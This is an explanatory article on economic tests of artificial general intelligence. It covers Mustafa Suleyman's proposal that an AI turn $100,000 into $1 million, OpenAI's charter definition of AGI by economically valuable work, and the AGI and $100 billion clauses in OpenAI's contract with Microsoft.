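# Economic tests of artificial general intelligence: profit, paid work and the $100,000 challenge

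## What it means to test AI by economic results

Economic tests of artificial intelligence (AI) measure the money a system earns or the paid work it does, whereas most other tests use exam questions or conversation. Economic tests raise the question of whether an AI that can make money or do paid work by itself is generally intelligent.

In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed that an AI should have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead* (2023) objected that most people would fail such a test, and that a spreadsheet script studying mutual funds might pass it. The first objection is strong, because if intelligent people routinely fail, then failing does not show a lack of intelligence. The second is weaker, since mutual funds do not multiply money tenfold in a few months, although a script could occasionally pass by making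 a reckless bet.

### AGI and the Turing test

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Most definitions include this but differ in what they add. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, traces the term to Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on military technology. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind, so usefulness at work was part of the idea from the start. In 2001 the AI researcher Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel.

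Legg and Goertzel defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine definitions and criticised this one for not specifying which tasks or which people. An economic criterion is one way to fill that gap, because it selects the tasks that somebody will pay for. METR's *AGI*, a short survey by an organisation that evaluates AI models, separates definitions by capability from definitions by economic effect, such as a 10% growth rate in world output. The same system can meet one kind of definition but not the other, and much of the dispute over economic tests comes from that.

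The Turing test is older and better known than economic tests. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A human interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one a person and one a machine, and each tries to pass for the human. If the interrogator cannot reliably tell which is which, the machine passes. Turing meant the test to be broad, since the interrogator could ask about almost any field of human activity.

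Since the arrival of chatbots, passing the Turing test has no longer been good evidence of broad ability. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-party game with 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, in five-minute conversations. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% of the time without that persona. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona 21% of the time. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA, so the test is measuring something other than ability.

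The interrogators probed knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and mostly made small talk. A witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and not intelligence directly. They think it still has some economic meaning, because a machine that passes can stand in for a person in jobs that consist of short conversations.

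Critics had reached a similar view before this experiment. Morris and colleagues argued that the test often shows how easy people are to fool. In Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*, Suleyman complained that a pass gives no information about what a system can do or understand, or whether it can plan over long periods. The test's loose rules were another problem. Fortune credits a chatbot called Eugene Goostman with the first pass, in 2014, while Jones and Bergen claim the first robust pass of the standard version for their 2025 study.

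### Agents and scaffolds

A language model on its own only produces text. To earn money, it has to act through tools, such as email, a browser or a payment card. An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions through such tools to reach a goal, though definitions vary widely. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions that range from programs whose workflow a language model controls to anything that interacts with the world while it generates output. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) treats agency as a matter of degree, with image classifiers near the bottom because they predict without acting.

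A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and repeated turns. *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which the start-up Bottleneck Labs gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol a live iPhone app and told it to grow the business for 24 hours. The scaffold included an unlocked Mac mini, two programs for operating it, a web browser and an email account. It also included a loop that sent the model the word "continue" at intervals, as 褚 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology press in *GPT-5.6当老板*. Running a business requires ongoing work, and without the loop the model would have stopped when it reached the end of its answer.

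An economic test therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Burnell and colleagues favour evaluating whole systems in this way, but concede that it makes a model's apparent intelligence depend on what engineers have built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Using tools is acceptable in business, so this matters less when a system passes a business test than when it fails. A failure may be due to the scaffold, and the same model might succeed a month later with a better one.

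### Profit tests, work definitions and set tasks

Three different things go under the name of an economic test, and people often run them together.

In a profit test, such as Suleyman's $100,000 challenge, the system must make a stated amount of money from a stated amount of capital. A parent runs a similar test by lending a teenager $100 to start a car wash and counting the cash in September, without grading how well the cars were washed.

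A work definition defines AGI by the share of economically valuable work at which a system outperforms humans. OpenAI's charter uses one, defining AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Success at a single task cannot show that a system meets this definition, because it covers many kinds of work. To turn a work definition into a test, somebody has to list the work, decide how to weight it and choose the humans for comparison.

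In an evaluation on set tasks, the system completes fixed assignments and graders judge the results, usually by comparing them with a professional's work. A restaurant owner does the same when asking an applicant to cook an omelette and a sauce before offering the job. The main examples for AI are GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, both from 2025. Burnell and colleagues recommend using evaluations of real-world work to predict economic effects, along with cognitive tests to help explain why a system failed.

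A result on one of these tests is weak evidence about the others. The teenager may turn a good profit with mediocre washing if there is no other car wash in town. The applicant may cook a perfect omelette without knowing how to run a busy kitchen. An automated trading program could in principle pass a profit test while being useless at nearly all paid work. So a claim that an AI "passed an economic test" needs to specify which kind of test it was.

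### Ability, friction and market conditions

An AI agent that loses money running a shop may lack the ability to run one. It may plan badly, lose track of stock or misread what customers want. The loss may instead come from deployment friction, meaning legal, organisational and technical obstacles that keep an able system from being used or from acting. For example, a bank may refuse to open an account for software, or a website may block automated visitors. The cause may also be market conditions, meaning demand, competition, prices and luck, which affect profit whatever the seller's ability.

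These explanations lead to different predictions, and a sandbox helps to distinguish between them. A sandbox is a closed or simulated environment where the designers can remove most obstacles and control the customers and rivals.

| Main cause of failure | In a sandbox | Outside it | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ability | Failure | Failure | A better model or scaffold |
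| Deployment friction | Success | Failure | Accounts, permissions, legal standing |
| Market conditions | Results move with simulated rivals and demand | Results move with real rivals and demand | A different market, with the same system |

Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by potential, not deployment, because a system might be technically capable of valuable work and still produce no economic value for legal, ethical or social reasons.

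The predictions in the table are harder to tell apart in practice. If friction is the problem, a system should succeed in the sandbox and fail outside it, but the same pattern appears if the sandbox leaves out the hard part of the job. For example, simulated customers may never lie, or may turn up without anyone having to find them. The system then fails outside because it lacks abilities the sandbox never tested. A better check is to remove the real-world obstacles and see whether the system succeeds. Bottleneck Labs partly did this by supplying accounts and permissions in advance, but its agent still brought in no new revenue. This suggests that missing permissions were not the whole explanation. Other kinds of friction may still have contributed, since 褚 also reports three hours lost to trouble with the Chrome browser. The test also covered only one day and one small app, so it is weak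 evidence either way.

Market conditions are also easy to misread. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka bahiste çuvalladı*, a Turkish news report from April 2026, describes an experiment in which AI models bet on English league football. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made a 34% profit on its first attempt and lost its entire stake on its second. Someone who saw only the first attempt might have credited the model with skill. But the difference does not prove that the betting market was responsible, because Burnell and colleagues warn that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task. To isolate the market's effect, a tester would have to keep the system the same, vary the rivals and the demand, and run each setting many times.

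The same caution applies to a pass. An agent can make money because it is able, because its organisers removed every obstacle, or because demand for its product happened to be high. Ability and friction also aren't fully separate, since human founders regularly get past unhelpful banks and broken websites, and doing so is part of being good at business. But no amount of skill gives a software agent the legal standing to sign a contract in its own name.

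### What "unaided" allows

Every economic test assumes that the AI does the work by itself, but the proposals are vague about what that means. OpenAI refers to "highly autonomous systems". Suleyman's test is meant to detect what he calls artificial capable intelligence (ACI), AI that can reach complex goals in the world with little human help. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* quotes a press account that describes this as "minimal human intervention". The Australian Computer Society's *A new Turing test should see if AI can make money* quotes Suleyman asking for "minimal oversight" and picturing a small team of human managers who oversee, double-check and implement. If people do the implementing, they could be doing a large share of the work.

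The loosest reading, that humans make no decisions, is hard to apply when a person carries out the AI's plan, because that person makes dozens of small choices, some of which may decide whether the business works. In an early experiment that ACS also describes, the writer Jackson Fall gave GPT-4 a $100 budget in March 2023 and prompted it to act as an entrepreneur, under the name HustleGPT. GPT-4's instructions were to buy a cheap web domain and set up a site that would link to eco-friendly products. Most of the strategy came from the model, but a person was there to carry it out.

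At the other extreme, "unaided" could mean that humans do nothing at all. This is too strict to be useful at present, because an agent that needs a person to open its bank account would fail at the first step, and the result would reflect banking rules rather than the agent's ability.

Researchers have proposed scales that include partial autonomy. Morris and colleagues define six levels, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent. At the second-highest level, the AI leads while a human gives guidance or performs subtasks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks systems by the user's role. If the user is an "approver", the agent asks for help only when it gets stuck, reaches a high-risk point or needs consent. An "observer" can read the logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency switch. The difference matters for a profit test because an approver who vetoes bad ideas has contributed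 to the profit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes autonomy from capability, since an agent can act without supervision and still do the job badly.

The most workable meaning is that humans make no decisions, and that the test's rules list in advance the human acts allowed, such as signing a lease or passing an identity check. The list has to cover the preparation as well as the run. At Bottleneck Labs, people chose the company, provided the bank account and payment card, and registered the email address. According to 褚, they also arranged App Store permissions beforehand so that Apple's human reviewers would not delay the agent. This help doesn't make the experiment unfair, but an agent that had to start from nothing would have faced a harder test.

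Some dates for orientation:

- **April 2018:** OpenAI publishes its charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work.
- **June 2023:** Suleyman's proposal for a $100,000 profit test reaches the press.
- **December 2024:** TechCrunch reports that Microsoft and OpenAI have a financial definition of AGI, which METR gives as $100 billion in profits.
- **2025:** Researchers publish GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, which compare AI output with that of paid professionals.
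- **July 2026:** Bottleneck Labs gives GPT-5.6 Sol a real app business for a day and records no new revenue.
- **September 2026:** OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and its president suggests that people may later date AGI to about this model, a claim that independent researchers dispute in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

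## The case for a profit test: turning $100,000 into $1 million

Suleyman's profit test comes from *The Coming Wave*, his September 2023 book on AI and synthetic biology, where he calls it the Modern Turing Test. akos.ma's *Notes about The Coming Wave by Mustafa Suleyman* gives the AI's single instruction as "Go make $1 million on Amazon in a few months", starting with an investment of $100,000. Suleyman (2023) had published a slightly wider version earlier, in July, in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million*, with "a retail web platform" in place of Amazon.

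The AI has to invent something and sell it to the public, and this retail setting matters as much as the sum. A Language Log blogger who had seen only a headline at first thought the proposal was a test of automated trading, and wondered why anyone would measure intelligence that way. After reading further, he compared it to an extended episode of *Shark Tank*, the television show where entrepreneurs pitch products to investors.

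### From product idea to sale

In the press account that Language Log quotes, the AI researches an e-commerce opportunity, generates blueprints for a product, finds a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, writes a listing, and sells the item on Amazon or Walmart.com. Suleyman adds dealing with logistics hubs, negotiating contracts and running marketing campaigns.

Suppose the product is a folding dog bowl. In the research step, the agent compares prices, sales rankings and customer complaints, and works out whether a better bowl would be profitable after factory costs, freight and platform fees. This takes numerical reasoning and judgement about demand that nobody has measured. To design the bowl, the agent has to turn a complaint like "leaks at the hinge" into specifications that a factory can follow, including materials and dimensions, which takes some engineering knowledge.

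Finding a manufacturer is mostly a social task. The agent writes to strangers, compares quotes, negotiates the minimum order and tries to notice when a supplier is lying. It can't handle a sample, so it must rely on photographs or a person's description. Writing the listing is the easiest step, and Suleyman conceded in 2023 that GPT-4 was already good at drafting copy. Selling takes longest, because the agent has to adjust prices and advertising, answer complaints, and reorder before stock runs out while keeping enough cash to pay for the order.

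Suleyman names two technical obstacles to doing all this in sequence, hierarchical planning and reliable memory. Hierarchical planning means breaking a goal into subgoals and keeping them consistent. If the factory runs three weeks late, for example, the agent has to move the advertising campaign too. Without reliable memory, the agent would forget what it had promised the factory.

### Why money might be a good measure

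Suleyman mainly argues that a language model can describe a business long before it can run one. ACS makes the same point about HustleGPT, the $100 experiment with GPT-4, which got as far as a strategy and some draft text. A plan counts in a profit test only after somebody has carried it out and customers have paid.

The test also requires an agent to combine many skills over a long period, in steps that depend on each other. If launching a product took 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, and any failure were fatal, the agent would succeed only about 36% of the time. On an exam, which averages over its questions, getting 95% right would earn a top grade. A real business can survive some failures, since a seller can rewrite a bad listing or drop a bad supplier. But the agent has to notice the mistake and recover from it, which short exam questions rarely test.

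Profit is also fairly hard to fake. Customers spend their own money and don't care whether they are part of a test, whereas the interrogators in a Turing test can fall for a good persona. In Moonshots Podcast's *moonshots ep216 mustafa suleyman agi race transcript* (2025), Suleyman argued that people should measure agents' economic performance in "dollars and cents", as they do the economy itself. The organisers could still cheat by buying the dog bowls themselves or counting sales that are later refunded, but an auditor can check bank statements and refunds. The answers also can't leak into a model's training data, because nobody yet knows next autumn's demand for dog bowls.

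A profit test has no maximum score. An exam stops at 100%, so it can't rank systems once several score close to that. Suleyman's pass mark is $1 million, but an agent can earn more than that, and one that made $3 million would visibly have done better than one that made $1 million. The examiners also don't need to be good at business, because they only have to count the money.

I find none of these as persuasive as a defence that Kenny Easwaran gave in a comment on Language Log.

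He argued that the test detects whether a system will make a big difference in the world by itself, and was never meant to detect human-level intelligence. Anything that can reliably turn $100,000 into $1 million, he reasoned, will soon amass a lot of wealth and power. This answers Hackaday's complaint that most people would fail, since a skill that few people have is the kind that would make an AI economically important. But the argument requires the system to succeed reliably, because a single success may be luck. An agent that could keep multiplying its money tenfold would have $100 million after three rounds, if demand held up.

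### Capability instead of general intelligence

Suleyman proposed this as a test for ACI, not AGI. He complained that public debate focused either on the AI already on people's phones or on a speculative AGI at some uncertain future date. He thought that systems between the two would arrive before AGI and have an immense effect on jobs and companies, and that people could use a simple test to recognize when such systems had arrived.

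At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, he also called intelligence a hazy concept and a distraction from what systems can do, Business Insider (2024) reported. Two years later, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) instead proposed a "Turing-AGI Test" meant to settle whether somebody has built AGI itself.

Aiming lower makes Suleyman's test easier to defend, because a pass doesn't have to prove that a system can do everything. But ACI covers complex goals in general, and the test covers only one kind. Language Log pointed out that people in other fields might define ACI by managing a lawsuit, running a psychology experiment or overseeing a home renovation. Suleyman would presumably reply that most business runs through screens, so an AI that can run a shop from a computer can do much other work from one. That seems plausible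 for marketing or purchasing, but less so for managing a lawsuit.

### How fast tenfold growth is

A shorter time limit makes the test harder because the money must grow faster. If money grows at a constant monthly rate *g* for *n* months, tenfold growth requires (1 + *g*)^*n* = 10, so *g* = 10^(1/*n*) − 1.

| Time limit | Growth needed per month |
|---|---|
| 3 months | about 115% |
| 6 months | about 47% |
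| 12 months | about 21% |

On the three-month schedule, $100,000 has to become about $215,000 after one month and $464,000 after two. "A few months" could mean three or six, and these are very different tests. The entrepreneur Nina Schick set the limit at six months in a 2024 speech reported by Analytics India Magazine.

Selling physical goods makes the short version even harder, because money spent on stock doesn't grow until the stock sells. Suppose manufacturing and shipping take six weeks and selling the batch takes another six. A six-month test then has room for two batches, and each must multiply the money by about 3.2 after all costs. A three-month test has room for only one, so the agent must take in ten dollars for every dollar it spends on bowls, freight and advertising. It could speed this up by taking pre-orders or buying on credit, but Suleyman doesn't say whether it may borrow.

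Without a time limit, the test would be almost meaningless, because Hackaday's mutual-fund script would turn $100,000 into $1 million in about 34 years at a steady 7% a year.

### The 2026 wording and what it leaves open

In January 2026 Suleyman restated the test, asking whether an agent can "take $100,000 and legally turn it into $1 million". *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million* (Agarwal, 2026), which quotes him, also reports that he sees ACI as the next big milestone on the way to AGI. He described the test again a month later in a *Financial Times* interview, which Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) summarises.

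| | 2023 | January 2026 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Amazon or another retail web platform | Not stated | Invent a product, build a business and market it |
| Time limit | A few months | Not stated | Not stated |
| Legality | Not stated | Must be legal | Not stated |

Read literally, the January version allows share trading and even Hackaday's long-running script. Suleyman probably didn't intend that, since he brought back the invented product within weeks. It looks more like an abbreviation than a new test. Anyone running the test should restore the retail setting and the time limit.

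Adding the word "legally" improves the test, because under the 2023 wording an agent could have passed by selling counterfeit handbags on Amazon. The money would also need a legal owner. Suleyman told Moonshots Podcast that legal personhood for AI is "extremely not on the table", so a person or company would have to hold the account and answer for what the agent does. In a BBC interview from September 2026, reported in *Inteligența artificială ar putea rivaliza cu oamenii* (Dima, 2026), he warned that AI systems able to set their own goals, earn money and own assets could compete with humans for resources. An agent that passed his test would earn money, but humans would still set its goal and own its assets. Even so, Suleyman thought in 2023 that there should be a discussion, and likely a pause, before anyone released such a system.

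Four other rules are missing from every version:

- **What counts as $1 million.** The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* reads it as profit, but "make $1 million" could also mean revenue or a final balance. An agent that sold $100,000 of stock at cost, and did so ten times over, would have $1 million in revenue and no profit at all. At a 10% net margin, $1 million in profit would take $10 million in sales.
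- **How many attempts are allowed.** A commenter on Language Log asked how many failed products an agent may have before and after its one hit. A company could also run a hundred agents and announce only the one that succeeded.
- **How much humans may help.** Suleyman lets a person open the bank account, sign documents and "approve various points". The small team of managers who oversee and implement belongs to his picture of companies after a pass, so the test itself is stricter than that. But "various points" could mean three approvals or three hundred.
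- **Who pays for computing.** If running the model cost $500 a day, a six-month test would use up about $90,000, nearly the whole stake. An agent whose developer covers that bill is taking a much easier test.

The final balance, after refunds, debts and computing costs, best fits the phrase "turn it into $1 million" and is the hardest measure to inflate.

### Suleyman's forecasts

In June 2023 The Decoder reported Suleyman's prediction that AI would create and sell products autonomously within two years. His own essay a month later was more careful, stating that something like this "could be as little as two years away". In his book, as quoted in Bayesian Investor's review *The Coming Wave* (2023), he expects a pass "with a few minor human interventions within the next year" and a fully autonomous one probably within three to five years. The test permits some human help, so the one-year forecast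 is arguably the relevant one.

The one-year and two-year forecasts both failed, by Suleyman's own account. In December 2025 he told Moonshots Podcast that "agents don't really work yet", though he expected them to become very good in the next couple of years. A host took this to mean that agents would start passing the test in 2027, and Suleyman neither confirmed nor corrected the date. He expected AI to pass the test before it solves science and engineering, because workplaces produce records that developers can train on and people can steer an agent as it works. In an interview with Bloomberg (2025) the same month, he was "pretty certain" that an autonomous agent would be buying the interviewer's Christmas presents a year later, though spending money is a good deal easier than earning it.

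His other forecasts are less precise. At Davos in 2024, according to Business Insider, he expected AI with these business skills to be cheap and widely available within five years, and certainly before 2030. This is later than his 2023 dates, but it is a bigger claim, because the first system to pass could be expensive and rare. *3 tech pioneers on the biggest AI breakthroughs* (Fell, 2024) gives the period as "within the next decade", which may be a loose paraphrase of the same view.

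By February 2026 he had become much more confident. In Stellar Moments' paraphrase, he believed that models would pass during 2026 and pointed to agents that were already taking actions for their users. In the same interview he predicted that AI would be able to do most of a professional's daily tasks within 12 to 18 months, a forecast that gave Angelo (2026) its headline, *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*. It is odd that he expects AI to pass the profit test first, since founding a company and multiplying its money tenfold looks harder than an accountant's ordinary work. One explanation is that an AI needs to succeed only once to pass the test, but would have to do the job well every day to replace accountants.

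The 2026 forecast expires at the end of December. The *Mustafa Suleyman* page on Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous record of AI predictions, lists the book's five-year forecast as open until 2028. Suleyman doesn't name a judge in any of his statements. He and the Moonshots hosts have agreed to open champagne when an AI passes, but they didn't settle who would tell them it had. A company that claimed a pass would therefore have to find someone independent to check its accounts, its failed attempts and the decisions its staff made.

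## The case for a test by work: OpenAI's charter and the $100 billion clause

An AI can pass a profit test by succeeding in one business. In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed a much broader standard in an *AI Magazine* article called *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test", in which AI programs would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Researchers would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

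This makes the test a scale, on which researchers could report 5% one year and 8% the next. Nilsson also thought researchers should build general-purpose systems that can learn a job as a new employee does, rather than write a special program for each of thousands of jobs. Otherwise the fraction could rise one narrow program at a time, and most people wouldn't call a collection of unrelated programs general intelligence.

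OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, applies a similar idea with a threshold, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the wording had not changed since at least March 2019.

### What the words require

The phrase "highly autonomous" excludes tools that a person has to run, such as combine harvesters and spreadsheets, even though they outperform people at cutting wheat and adding columns. "Highly" is weaker than "fully", so the definition allows some human help, but the charter doesn't specify how much.

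"Outperform" sets a higher bar than Nilsson's test, which only required machines to do a job acceptably. A system that only matched professionals at everything would not qualify, so a high score on an evaluation like GDPval, which counts ties in the AI's favour, would not prove that a system had met the definition.

The charter doesn't specify which humans an AI must outperform either. An AI may draft better contracts than the average solicitor but worse ones than the best. It is also unclear whether speed and price count. Suppose an AI translates a text slightly worse than a professional would, but in one minute and for 20 cents. A publisher of novels would probably think the human had performed better, while a company that sells toasters might prefer the AI for its manuals. The professional may well use AI too, in which case the test would compare an AI alone with a person using AI.

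"Economically valuable work" includes physical work. Legg and Goertzel's definition covered only cognitive tasks, but the charter has no such limit, so on a literal reading AGI needs robots that can lift a patient or repair a boiler. Unpaid work is harder to measure. Raising one's own children has obvious economic value, but without a wage that value is hard to compare with the value of accountancy.

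### Why define AGI by work

The best argument for this definition is that it describes something most people would care about. Most households live on wages. If AI systems outperform humans at most paid work, employers have a reason to stop hiring people for it, whether or not the systems understand anything. People who disagree about machine understanding could still agree that this had happened.

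The definition also fits the rest of the charter, in which OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". A definition based on resemblance to the human brain would give little idea of when those commitments mattered most. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to start assisting it. This promise depends directly on the definition, because a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years, and nobody can estimate that chance without knowing what counts as success.

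A test by work is also broader. Suleyman's agent could pass his test with one product that happened to sell well, but a system couldn't do nursing, accountancy and bricklaying by luck. Researchers would also find it harder to pick tasks that suit their favourite system, because employers have already picked the tasks by paying for them. A developer who trained a model to do well on such a test would have made something useful.

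However, this threshold comes late. OpenAI expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI, so a government that waited for AGI in this sense would miss much of the disruption. Nilsson's scale would be more useful to that government.

### "Most" in an economy of four occupations

"Most" means more than half of some total, so its meaning here depends on which total is used. For example, an economy might have 100 workers in four occupations, and an AI might outperform humans at everything bookkeepers and software engineers do but at nothing care workers and drivers do.

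| Occupation | Workers | Pay per worker | Total pay | Distinct tasks | AI outperforms humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 50 | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 20 | No |
| Drivers | 20 | $40,000 | $0.8 million | 10 | No |
| Bookkeepers | 20 | $50,000 | $1.0 million | 40 | Yes |
| Software engineers | 10 | $200,000 | $2.0 million | 30 | Yes |
| **Total** | **100** | | **$5.3 million** | **100** | |

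The AI qualifies as AGI if we count tasks or wages. It outperforms humans at 70% of the tasks, and the work it does better accounts for $3.0 million of the $5.3 million in wages, or about 57%. It doesn't qualify if we count workers or occupations, because it outperforms humans at the work of only 30 people in 100 and in two of the four occupations, which isn't "most".

The task count is the easiest to manipulate, because it depends on how finely the work is divided. If a researcher split the 20 care tasks into 60 smaller ones, the AI's share would fall from 70% to 50%, although neither the AI nor the economy had changed. Counting workers avoids this problem and gives the best idea of how many people the AI affects. But "economically valuable" most naturally suggests weighting by wages, which are at least a rough measure of what employers think the work is worth, though this counts one engineer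 as much as almost seven care workers.

### When automated work becomes cheap

Even with an agreed count, the denominator changes once people start using the AI. Suppose competition cuts the price of bookkeeping and software by 90%, and customers buy the same amount as before. Work that used to cost $3.0 million now costs $0.3 million, while care and driving still cost $2.3 million. The AI's share of spending on work drops from 57% to about 12%.

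The 30 former bookkeepers and engineers then find new work that the AI can't do, at $50,000 each. This adds $1.5 million to the total, and the AI's share falls to about 7%. By this measure the AI no longer counts as AGI, even though its abilities haven't changed.

One remedy is to weight automated work by what people would charge to do it. The AI's share is then $3.0 million out of $6.8 million, or 44%. That is still less than half, but for a better reason, which is that the AI doesn't outperform people at the new jobs. The other remedy is to fix the list of work at some date, such as 2018. That makes a pass permanent, but fixed lists go out of date. A list from 1800 would be mostly farm work, and machines driven by a few people now do most of that.

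The moving list seems closer to what "general" should mean, since a general system ought to be able to learn new jobs as they appear. It is also much more demanding, because people will keep moving to whatever work machines do badly, so a system could improve for years without reaching the threshold.

### The contract with Microsoft

These ambiguities matter more because OpenAI and Microsoft also put the definition in a contract, where a great deal of money depended on it.

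In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. In the same announcement, it described AGI differently from the charter, as a system that could master a subject as well as the world's leading experts, and master more subjects than any one person could, combining "the skills of Curie, Turing, and Bach". A system could outperform most bookkeepers and still fall far short of that mastery.

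The 2019 contract used the charter's definition almost word for word, although Willison remarked that a contract depending on AGI would need something more concrete. The 36-page agreement became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Its one notable change is the singular "a highly autonomous system". Under the charter's plural, a large collection of specialised programs might qualify together, whereas the contract appears to require a single system that does everything, as Nilsson would have wanted.

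OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, which Microsoft's licences would not cover. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, pointed out that the board had little guidance for this decision. OpenAI had just shown its staff a five-level scale, from chatbots to AI that can do the work of an entire organisation, but none of the levels was labelled AGI.

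### The $100 billion threshold

When Microsoft invested a further $10 billion in 2023, the companies added a second definition, "Sufficient AGI", to their contract. Under this definition, Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI could generate the maximum profits investors were entitled to. This account comes from the news site The Information, as summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The Information had reported in December 2024 that those profits were about $100 billion for OpenAI's earliest investors combined, and its later report put Microsoft's share at $92 billion at the time.

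Court documents have since supported the second figure, though not the wording of the clause. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning papers from early 2023 with that goal.

The threshold makes more sense as a way to pay off investors than as a definition of intelligence. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn. Once it had a system that could make enough money to pay them up to the cap, it would have met its obligation to them and could keep its later technology for its mission. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, in which OpenAI writes its investors a cheque for their capped return, says "bye", and goes back to running the company for the benefit of humanity.

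The clause concerned a system's ability to generate profit, which people often confuse with profit that a company has made. When The Decoder first covered the threshold, it wrote that the systems "need to generate" about $100 billion. Its later article corrects this, explaining that the AI didn't have to earn the money for the clause to take effect. A company might own a system that could earn $100 billion but report no profit because it spends everything on new data centres. It might also earn $100 billion from a less capable system because it has a famous brand and a good sales team. Google, for example, has made far more than that from search advertising, although its search engine isn't considered AGI.

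An ability that nobody has yet exercised is hard to prove. OpenAI would have needed to forecast sales, costs and competition over many years, and Microsoft had to approve the method. Microsoft had a reason to withhold approval, because it would lose its exclusive rights if OpenAI met the test.

The clause's $100 billion is 100,000 times the $1 million in Suleyman's test, but the clause was easier in one respect. Suleyman's test requires the agent to make the business decisions itself, whereas the reported wording of the clause doesn't prevent OpenAI's managers from making them and counting the proceeds as the system's.

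### The expert panel and the end of the clause

By 2025 the two companies were openly in dispute over the clause. According to The Decoder, Microsoft was withholding approval for OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the clause removed, and one compromise under discussion was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", a more distant threshold. OpenAI was paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue at the time. The contract also reportedly barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. This affected Suleyman, whom Microsoft had hired to reduce its dependence on OpenAI. He complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its contractual obligations.

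The settlement of October 2025 took the final decision away from OpenAI's board. OpenAI (2025) announced that it could still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself from then on. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies didn't disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use. Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, appeared on a podcast together and turned out to have no shared definition of AGI. A panel reduces the conflict of interest, but its members would still have had to decide what "most" means.

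In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said jointly that their contract's definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They amended the agreement again in April. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap.

Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, adding "as far as I can tell". Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, drew the same conclusion without the caveat. Both were inferring this, because the April announcement never mentions AGI. The two sets of published terms suggest that they are right about most of the money, but the rest is less certain.

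| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, with a cap |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 if that comes first | Not mentioned |
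| Limits on computing power if Microsoft builds AGI with OpenAI's technology | Until OpenAI declares AGI | Not mentioned |

The first two changes removed the main financial reasons to argue about AGI. Only the full contract would show whether the terms in the last two rows still depend on a declaration of AGI, or whether the companies dropped those terms without announcing it.

### OpenAI's revenue beside the threshold

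OpenAI has grown quickly since The Information reported the threshold. In September 2026 Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's revenue at close to $70 billion a year. The $100 billion threshold is for profit, not revenue, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI is 70% of the way there.

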